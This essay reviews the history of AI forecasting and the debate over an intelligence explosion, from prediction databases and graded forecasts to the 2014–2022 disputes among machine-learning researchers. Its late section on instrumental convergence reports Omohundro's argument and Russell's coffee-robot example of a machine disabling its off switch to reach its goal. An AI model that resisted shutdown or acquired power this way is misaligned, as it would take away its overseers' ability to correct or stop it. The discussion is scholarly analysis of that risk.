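Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters." If research stopped in 2040 because governments had banned it, his conclusion would still stand, since a ban is a defeater. The logic is sound, but a supporter who can add new defeaters afterwards can never be proved wrong. Forecasters can avoid this problem by including defeaters in their estimates from the start. Someone who gives superintelligence a 40% chance by 2060, after allowing for wars, bans and shortages, cannot use a defeater as an excuse if it fails to arrive.

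Finally, confirmation might come too late to act on. In Yudkowsky's speed explosion, an observer who waits for three doublings, to be sure that each is quicker than the last, has used up three and a half of the series' four years. Waiting for fewer doublings leaves more time to act but makes it harder to tell an explosion from a run of luck. People watching any accelerating process face this trade-off, and they can ease it only by agreeing beforehand on early signs that would be much more probable if an explosion were coming.

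### The 2012 study and its spreadsheet error

If a claim is hard to test, one can still examine the record of the people who make it. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute's successor, MIRI, so neither was among those who dismissed the subject.

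Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability, or, for a group of experts, the median expert's date. He left dates unchanged when they referred to AI somewhat below or above the human level, because the two kinds were about equally common. He also had to interpret phrases such as "during this century", which might mean a range or a deadline.

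These rules could distort what people meant. AI Impacts notes in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably agrees with someone who expects it "within about 100 years", but the midpoint rule might place them fifty years apart. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong released a version of the database without his estimates and invited others to check his work by deciding on their criteria in advance and then producing their own estimates.

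The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. More than a third fell about 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same errors.

Forecasters could say every decade that AI is twenty years away, as the old joke has it, without being mistaken. If AI, as long as it has not arrived, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, the median arrival date is always about twenty years off. However, this assumes that years of research bring AI no nearer, and few forecasters have believed that.

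Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the suspicion that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (−0.017), whereas the law implies that older people predict shorter waits. Such wishful thinking may still explain a particular forecast, but it does not explain the forecasts as a group.

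The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Several columns recorded how each forecaster had reached a prediction, and one was headed "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, this meant either an expert who relied on intuition alone or a non-expert who relied on experts. It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts that Armstrong and Sotala had reported.

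As a result, Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter who published a quotation that Minsky disowned, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding of what the data meant. He added that Grace could spot the error only because the data were public. The 2014 paper repeats the comparison, so the spreads it gives, 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, are no more reliable.

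AI Impacts, the project for which Grace wrote, had sorted the forecasters into four groups. Armstrong calculated how far ahead each group's predictions lay, and Grace printed his figures:

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
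| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although the data are sparse. AI Impacts reduced the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person. Among those made since 2000, the median date by which AI was judged more likely than not was 2033 for the 13 from AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 from other AI researchers. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, which could explain the gap without any difference in knowledge. People who volunteer a prediction in public may also be unusual, and surveys of similar groups gave dates roughly a decade later.

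The sample is narrow in other ways too. Muehlhauser traced 23 of the predictions to a single series of interviews by the transhumanist Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. The six predictions made before 1980 were all more optimistic than the typical later one, but those in a larger early survey were not, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. The data therefore give good reason to distrust any one person's predicted date, but they cannot show that experts know nothing or that the field was once wildly optimistic.

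### Grading arguments instead of dates

Armstrong and Sotala, now with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also wanted a way to judge a prediction before its date arrives. Armstrong and colleagues treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and distinguish four types:

- *Timelines* give the date of a milestone, as Turing did for his imitation game.
- *Scenarios* state what will follow if something happens. For example, if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment.
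- *Plans* claim that a course of action will succeed, such as building AI by scanning and simulating a brain.
- *Issues and metastatements* concern obstacles to AI or the field as a whole, such as the claim that AI is impossible without a new theory of knowledge.

Kurzweil's 2045 is a timeline, while Good's intelligence explosion is a scenario, so evidence against one may leave the other untouched.

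The grader next looks for the part of a claim that could turn out to be false. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that AI is impossible. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove, and Lucas thought people could see that such sentences are true. His argument puts no limit on what a machine could do in practice, so nobody can test it as it stands. But the grader can extract and check a weaker claim, that advanced AI will have trouble reasoning about itself. This may disappoint the original author, and the new claim usually rules out less but is more likely to be true.

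The grader then looks for hidden assumptions to find the exact point on which two sides disagree, since people who argue in general terms often fail to address each other's claims. Lucas, for example, assumed that a real program resembles an ideal reasoner that knows everything its axioms imply, but programs, like people, can prove only a small part of what follows from their premises.

Trends are harder to examine, because their causes may be unknown. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether a trend would have survived if history had gone differently. Hanson's series of revolutions does badly. Industry might have begun in ancient Greece, or much later if Europe had lacked coal, and either would have changed the pattern. Moore's law does well, because it is hard to imagine a modern market economy in which it would not have held. But the result depends on the tester's view of history,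 and passing the test does not show how long a trend will continue.

When evidence and analysis run out, forecasts rely on judgement. According to research by the psychologist James Shanteau, how well experts judge depends mainly on the task. They do well when the task repeats, when they can break the problem into parts and, above all, when they soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but someone who predicts the date of human-level AI may never get it. AI forecasters can earn more trust by making smaller predictions along the way or by building an explicit model, since simple models often outperform the experts who design them.

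Armstrong and colleagues recommend giving non-experts no credibility based on who they are. They say a reader should ask whether an argument would be equally convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

They also separate *grind*, which more work and money will deliver, from *insight*, which needs unexpected ideas. People can predict grind fairly well, as Moore's law shows. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew how to predict when that would happen. They were right, since the proof by Alpöge and Claude surprised forecasters. But the proof also blurs the distinction, because if machines can produce insights given more computing power, some problems of insight become problems of grind. Forecasters who derive a date for AI from the growth of computing power assume, usually without argument, that only grind remains.

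### Verdicts on five famous predictions

In the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting, four researchers planned for ten people to spend two months on problems such as language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves, and expected a significant advance on at least one. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available. The four knew what computers could do, had solved related problems and had divided the work sensibly. But the forecast was badly wrong. They had assumed that what people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, would be easy to program. They also had to assume that most of the brain's processing is unnecessary, since a leading computer of the time, the IBM 701, had only 73,728 bits of memory.

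Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI looked far less trustworthy. He had no background in the field, contradicted those who did, and supported his claims mainly with his own judgement. Yet he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade, and he understood why the ambiguity of language would defeat the programs of the day. He was wrong to suggest that digital computers were close to their limits. The graders admit that their criteria would have favoured Dartmouth over Dreyfus, and conclude that such criteria are only weak evidence. That conclusion is fair, since the method failed on two of its five test cases.

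John Searle supported his view of machine understanding by imagining himself in a room, following written rules that let him answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word. That is not a prediction about what machines will do, but Armstrong and colleagues extracted three from the intuitions behind it:

- Philosophical work on the nature of understanding may help people to design better AI.
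- Programs that manipulate symbols with labels such as "red" and "block" will not succeed, because the labels give them no grasp of what the words mean.
- A project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind.

They counted the first two as correct because researchers had moved away from symbolic programs. That shift supports the prediction about symbols but does not show that philosophy helped. They thought it too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components, and in 2026 it is still hard to grade. The leading systems are neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, that run on ordinary digital chips, so they could count for or against the prediction.

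Kurzweil had made enough dated predictions to be scored. Armstrong and colleagues divided what *The Age of Spiritual Machines* said about 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged them in random order, and counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They made 531 assessments:

| Verdict | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
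| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

The graders found a success rate of 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. A separate exercise, which was neither blind nor randomised, found more failures, with 57% false or weakly false. Neither result has a baseline, since nobody scored a rival forecaster on the same statements. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147, and added that even the predictions considered wrong "were not all wrong". Because a forecaster who marks himself so generously will learn little from his mistakes, the graders trusted his model of computing trends more than his personal judgement. They rejected his wider law of accelerating returns, since a meteor or a second Black Death could have changed the timetable. His score for 2009 mostly reflects how well he foresaw the uses of cheaper computers, and is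 little evidence about an intelligence explosion in the 2040s.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal would try to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. Even a machine designed only to play chess would do these things, because each would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues accept the weak version of this claim, that such drives could emerge, but think the strong version, that they very probably would, needs more support. Humans are intelligent, but many do not seek power or try to become more rational, so Omohundro has to explain why machines would differ. Armstrong and colleagues still value his account as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, because designers can ask how a real system would depart from it. His argument is also relevant to Chalmers's motivational defeaters, since a machine without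 a drive to improve itself might build a better successor only if people told it to.

### Vinge's forecast taken apart

The same method can be applied to Vinge's 1993 paper. Its abstract predicts "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and an end to the human era shortly afterwards. Elsewhere Vinge gives the later deadline of 2030 for superhuman intelligence itself. Split into parts, the forecast looks like this:

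| Part of the forecast | Mark | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People will have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Testable now, once someone defines "means" | Nobody had created it by 2023 |
| It will not arrive before 2005 | Testable now | Correct |
| It will arrive by 2030 | Testable later | Undecided |
| If no singularity is coming, hardware will level off in the early 2000s | Testable now | Computing power kept growing |
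| Still more intelligent beings will follow, on a still shorter time scale | Testable later | Untested until the first one exists |
| Nobody can foresee what lies beyond the event | Conceptual | Depends on what counts as foreseeing |
| The human era will end | Rhetorical | Could mean extinction, loss of control or a merger with machines |

A critic can call the first part of Vinge's forecast a failure, but a supporter can answer that the chips and learning methods of 2023 were the means he predicted, and that engineers only had to use more of them. Vinge could have prevented this dispute by specifying what the means would be.

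His claim about hardware is better stated, but it gives little support to the prediction of a singularity. Continued growth in computing removes one reason for doubt, but computing could easily have kept improving with no singularity ahead. The claim's accuracy also depends on its wording, because the clock speeds of individual processors stopped rising in the mid-2000s, while total computing power continued to grow.

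The claim about shorter and shorter time scales is the intelligence explosion hypothesis. As with Good's argument, a missed deadline would not refute it, and for the same reason none of Vinge's correct forecasts so far directly supports it.

### The forecasting record to late 2026

The best evidence on how well people foresee AI comes from forecasts with clear questions and dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

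Artificial intelligence was an exception to this good showing. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) that participants underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters underestimated it most. For example, Williams notes that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. Events with a 2.3% probability happen about once in 43 tries, so a single miss could be bad luck. Several misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, although one unexpected advance can make several AI forecasts wrong at once.

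Forecasts that looked only to the end of 2025 came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecast with the best result on several standard tests. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. People can evidently extend a trend for a year with some success, though here too the large errors were underestimates.

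Some people who expected much faster progress have done better. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams judges that it has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo deserves credit for committing himself before ChatGPT existed. But people remember his scenario partly because it succeeded, and a fair test would also score the forgotten scenarios from the same year.

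Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a later scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Graders can already check the events it describes for 2025 and 2026, but these mostly involve AI becoming more capable and more useful to programmers, which many people who reject an intelligence explosion also expected. The events that distinguish the scenario come in 2027, so grading the earlier events in late 2026 cannot settle its central claim.

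Accurate near-term forecasts do count against people who thought such abilities were decades away, and they support Chalmers's premise that human-level AI is achievable before long. They are much weaker evidence about whether an explosion will follow, because different laws of growth can produce nearly the same early data. If each improvement triggered only half of another, Yudkowsky's *k* of 0.5, but companies kept adding money and chips, AI could reach the same milestones on the same dates as it would if *k* were about to pass 1. Someone who foresaw those milestones has therefore shown no special insight into whether *k* will pass 1. Forecasting an explosion is also a different skill from extending a trend, since it means predicting that the trend will bend sharply upwards. The superforecasters' errors are a reason to trust the group's low estimates of extreme outcomes less, but they do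 not show what the right estimates would be.

A more useful observation would be one that both sides agree in advance is far more probable if an explosion is coming. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for such an observation in a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. In the study, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science.

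The study measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines larger computers with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress counted as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The lack of a unit of intelligence was a problem here too, because someone has to decide when two very different models perform equally well. METR left this to an imaginary panel of experts judging the models' economic value, but some participants still seem to have understood the question differently.

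The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. METR concluded that this observation would resolve most of the disagreement. But nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters, whose odds rose about two and a half times. Either the experts already expected AI to succeed at such projects, or they thought that success would reveal little about acceleration. Either way, the result would give them little new reason to expect an explosion. METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because there were so few participants.

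The experts changed their forecasts more when they had to assume that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. An expert panel is also a poor substitute for a measurement, because it relies on the judgement that a test should remove.

The two groups disagreed even more about consequences. They considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected it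 to transform energy use. The superforecasters thought that physical barriers and human intervention would limit the effects. The two groups could therefore agree that AI research had sped up tenfold and still disagree about whether a singularity was under way.

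## 2014 to 2022: the dispute inside the machine-learning community

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that people may soon build machines more capable than themselves, that an intelligence explosion could follow, and that someone should work out beforehand how to make the result good for humanity. He hedged heavily, writing in the preface that many of his points were "probably wrong" (quoted in Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets*). But he also discussed machines that might destroy humanity so that nobody could switch them off, or turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) calls *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book".

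Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates also warned of the danger. Neural networks had recently begun to recognise speech and images well, so journalists asked the people who built these networks about the warnings.

### A philosopher at the AI conference

In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix, Arizona. Vincent Conitzer, who taught AI at Duke University, attended and described the reaction in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016). He could not recall a more controversial speaker in recent years. Several researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others asked their colleagues to keep an open mind, but Conitzer saw nobody endorse Bostrom's ideas. Most people were indifferent and went back to their research.

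At a panel after Bostrom's talk, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said that the talk had been blissfully devoid of any data, and the audience laughed in support. He acknowledged that the subject made this unavoidable. Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president and a member of its 2009 panel, doubted that the kind of intelligence explosion Bostrom described would happen. Neither Bostrom nor Dietterich had data on superintelligent machines, so both were relying on judgement, but the audience faulted only Bostrom for lacking evidence.

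Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, asked the audience to imagine that people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by discussing only how someone might abuse it. Conitzer thought this was an excellent point because some fears about AI will turn out to be unfounded, but he added that there must also be risks nobody has noticed yet. The history of DNA does not entirely support Vardi's point, since biologists did stop to discuss abuse and accidents at the 1975 Asilomar meeting, which AAAI's panel later took as its model, and their field flourished afterwards.

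Conitzer also sat on a panel about keeping AI beneficial. The moderator was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on the risks of powerful technologies. He asked whether the panellists would want a virtual assistant to be conscious, all else being equal, and nobody took up the question. When he asked whether it should feel pain, some people there answered that pain might help it learn to avoid bad actions. Conitzer suspected that his colleagues were uncomfortable because they did not know how to approach such questions. These researchers had agreed to discuss the long term, so hostility alone can't explain why the field said so little about it.

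### Why the subject cost researchers standing

Conitzer traced the reaction to the AI winters. Researchers had fought to make AI a respected science, and the winters had left them wary of anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype. They also earned their colleagues' respect through technical progress, such as a better algorithm for an established problem, whether or not they thought the philosophical questions important. A young researcher who wrote about superintelligence had no established problem to solve or rival method to beat, so she had little to gain and risked looking unserious.

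Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, drew the same lesson from the AI winters. In an interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said they came because people claimed things they couldn't deliver. He disliked even the claim that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, works like the brain, because it gave the method an aura of magic. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, complained in an interview quoted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks* that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress so far. If a few people who exaggerate can end everyone's funding, researchers have a reason to disapprove of even careful speculation by a colleague.

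Shane Legg has described this disapproval. He had worked with Marcus Hutter on defining intelligence, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s had put a person on the "lunatic fringe", and that DeepMind's founders still met a great deal of eye-rolling at conferences in 2010. Successful founders may enjoy recalling early scorn, but Legg's account fits what Conitzer saw in Phoenix. Despite this reception, Hassabis made an AI ethics board a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*.

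Funding also caused friction. During the Phoenix conference, someone at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science proposed spending 10% of the AI research budget on studying AI's effects on society. Conitzer remarked that when funds are tight, AI researchers may not welcome people who want to divert part of them. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reports that after a paper on deliberately malicious AI, some senior researchers contacted its authors, worried about how such work might affect AI funding.

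Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, collected the names that critics had used for people like him, including "alchemists", "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". He attributes part of the scepticism to a conflict of interest, because people find it hard to accept that a product is unsafe when their careers depend on it. That is plausible, but safety researchers have a conflict of interest too, because their grants depend on the danger being real. He also compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change against a scientific consensus, though he concedes that the evidence about superintelligent systems is weaker because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. The consensus he describes is mainly among AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they already believed in the danger.

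The critics had concerns beyond protecting their budgets. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, found that educated people quickly asked him about the singularity when they learned what he did for a living. In *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, published on Approximately Correct, he called the singularity "a quasi-religious event with no reliable definition or connection to science". As a student blogger, he had noticed that his articles about deep learning drew about ten times as many readers as his other data science articles, and he thought that charlatans were meeting the demand. He feared that voters and politicians who could not tell research from prophecy would regulate machine learning badly.

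The argument's reception also depended on who was making it. Bostrom was a philosopher, Hawking and Tegmark were physicists, and Musk was a businessman. In 2019 Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, published *Human Compatible*, which took superintelligence just as seriously. According to Slate Star Codex, the book was important partly because its existence proved that top scientists now considered the subject worth a book. Armstrong and his colleagues had advised readers to ask whether an argument would be equally convincing if it came from the Unabomber. By that standard Russell's profession should have made no difference. In practice, readers who can't assess an argument themselves look at who is making it, and researchers knew that most of the people making this one had never built a learning system.

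Peer disapproval had recently been a poor guide to which ideas would succeed. Most researchers in AI and machine learning had dismissed the work that led to deep learning, until the few who persisted began to get impressive results. Conitzer concluded that the field's predictions can be far off even in the short term, and that nobody could forecast AI accurately to the end of the century. This uncertainty is equally a reason to doubt Bostrom's scenarios and anyone who ruled them out.

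### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted dismissal came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, who had built AI systems at Google and served on AAAI's 2009 panel. In early 2015 he told Splinter that he didn't work on stopping AI from becoming evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might be badly crowded in hundreds of years, with people dying of pollution, but no one could do anything useful about it now. He repeated the comparison in March 2016, adding that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

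Ng's comparison contains a claim about how far off human-level AI is and a claim about usefulness. He based the first on machine translation. Computers had been trained on practically all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He inferred that people learn by a very different method and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The gap suggests that people learn differently, but it doesn't show how long it would take to find better algorithms, or that a machine must learn as efficiently as a person to do the same work.

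In 2019 Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that when to start preparing for a danger depends on how long the preparations take as well as how far away the danger is. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because governments and companies are spending heavily on more capable AI, while no one is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe.

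Russell's reply does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible* quotes him giving a timeline of about eighty years, which he considered more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. But his asteroid analogy is a weak answer to Ng's claim about usefulness. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know that they have to deflect it. In 2015 nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work, so safety methods designed then might have been useless for the machine that someone eventually built. Ng said he did not know how to work on the problem productively, so the best answer would be an example of productive work.

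### Whether a machine would resist its makers

LeCun thought superhuman machines were possible. Piatetsky (2014) asked him in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* whether AI would reach the singularity Kurzweil described. LeCun replied that people would have intelligent machines and that it was "clearly a matter of time". He objected to the idea that such machines would be dangerous. People fight for survival and dominance because evolution gave them those drives, and in his view AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless its designers built one in.

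Russell answered, much as Omohundro had argued in 2008, that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve most goals once it is off. He and LeCun argued about this on Facebook in 2019 with Bengio and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose it scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if not, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99. If it can disable its off switch and still deliver the coffee, its expected score rises to 1. A machine that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even if the chance of being switched off is only one in a million.

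LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. In the example, a penalty of 0.02 for touching the switch would be enough to stop the robot. He also expected designers to add penalties whenever a machine misbehaved in an unforeseen way. The two men disagreed more about engineering than about mathematics. Russell doubted that anyone can specify a machine's goal completely and correctly. A sufficiently capable machine would have the same reason to prevent a change to its goal as to protect its switch. LeCun's method works as long as people notice each mistake while they can still correct it. A later assessment, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, concluded that the participants did not significantly change their minds.

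The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell agreed that it might well understand this, but argued that it would have no reason to care, because its designers had not made avoiding those problems one of its goals. Greater ability would not change the program's goals, just as making a self-driving car a better driver does not lead it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

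This dispute was about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, not about whether an intelligence explosion was coming.

### Whether improvement would run away

A few researchers seemed to deny that superhuman machines were possible. The 2016 report of the hundred-year study that Horvitz had started at Stanford, the study's first, stated that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell believed that serious AI researchers had never publicly said this before, and compared it to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no argument for the claim, and he suspected "tribalism", an urge to defend AI against what looked like an attack. His reading may be a little harsh, since the sentence begins "Unlike in the movies" and may refer only to robots in films.

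Toby Walsh's position was more typical and more precise. He predicted superhuman AI in thirty or forty years, as he said many of his colleagues did, which is far sooner than the centuries Chalmers allowed for human-level AI. Walsh doubted only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. Besides the fast-thinking dog, he gave five arguments:

- *Anthropocentrism.* Supporters treat the human level as a tipping point, though Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are not so special. One answer is that the human level matters for a practical reason. People currently do the work of improving AI, and once machines can do it, a laboratory can add researchers by buying computers. Walsh replies that even superhuman machines might not be good enough at this work to start a runaway process.
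- *Meta-intelligence.* Getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but being better at recognising speech had not improved deep learning, which people still had to do. Walsh considered this one of the strongest arguments, and it described the systems of 2016 correctly. But machine-learning research is also a task, so the argument loses its force if machines learn to do that task well.
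- *Diminishing returns.* AI systems tend to improve quickly at first and then only with great difficulty. This denies Chalmers's proportionality thesis directly, so only evidence about the returns to research effort can answer it.
- *Limits of intelligence.* Intelligence may have a ceiling, just as primates seem to have a limit on how many stable relationships they can keep up, which for people is between 100 and 250. Walsh admits that there is no reason to think we are near any such ceiling, but he sees little reason to think it must be far above us.
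- *Computational complexity.* Some problems grow so fast that extra speed hardly helps. If the work doubles with every item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. But this is often true only of the worst cases, as Walsh says, and people face the same limits without being held to the level of chimpanzees.

When Gomes asked about the singularity in *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, LeCun replied that what looks like exponential growth may be the start of an S-curve, an objection Kurzweil had already faced. LeCun expected progress to hit some physical, economic or social limit.

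François Chollet, who later created Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks, tried to show in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that improvement would taper off. He started from the impression that science advances at a steady rate even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. In his view, physics progressed no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years, because important discoveries had become harder to make.

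To illustrate the point, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that she can make with 100 units of effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. These figures do not fit Chollet's description of the decline as exponential. An exponential decline keeps the same ratio at every step, so the third figure would have been about 120. The simulation supports the claim that early arrivals take the best discoveries, but not the steeper decline he needed for the next step of his argument.

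In that step, an AI applies each discovery about intelligence to itself. Suppose that each discovery is worth half as much as the one before. The machine's total knowledge approaches a limit, and so does its speed, which depends on that knowledge. Eventually each discovery takes the same time but brings half the benefit, and progress fades "like that of a frustrated grad student". The arithmetic is correct, but the stagnation comes from assuming that the machine is using up a finite stock of discoveries. Chollet, who told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog", concedes that growth could be exponential at first if the stock of big discoveries is large. That might be enough for Chalmers, who needs growth to continue only until machines reach superintelligence.

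Chollet returned to the subject in 2017 with a widely read essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried to show only that Chollet had not ruled out an explosion, not that one would happen.

Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, so it does not contain all possible problems in equal measure. He compared two ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One always gives heads a 73% chance, and it works only for a coin with that bias. The other, Laplace's rule, gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, which is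 1/2 before any toss and 5/6 after four heads in a row. Laplace's rule soon becomes accurate for a coin with any bias, so it is more general, although it would be useless in a world where the past could not be used to predict the future. Yudkowsky concluded that intelligence can be more or less general in the same way, and that a machine could be more general than a person.

Chollet also argued that intelligence alone cannot confer that much power, since people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world or solve all its outstanding problems. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains are nearly the same, and that even Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than the average. The smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but nobody could have inferred from that whether people could reach the Moon. This reply defeats the inference from human geniuses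 to machines, but it does not establish how much a larger or faster mind would gain. The comparison with chimpanzees is only one data point on that question.

A third argument was that no single machine could build AI alone, because it takes a whole civilisation a long time, with books, tools and millions of people. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying any human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about it. This shows that a machine can overtake a civilisation's knowledge in one field. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could practise against itself very quickly. A machine that designs AI has to train and test new systems, which takes time and money.

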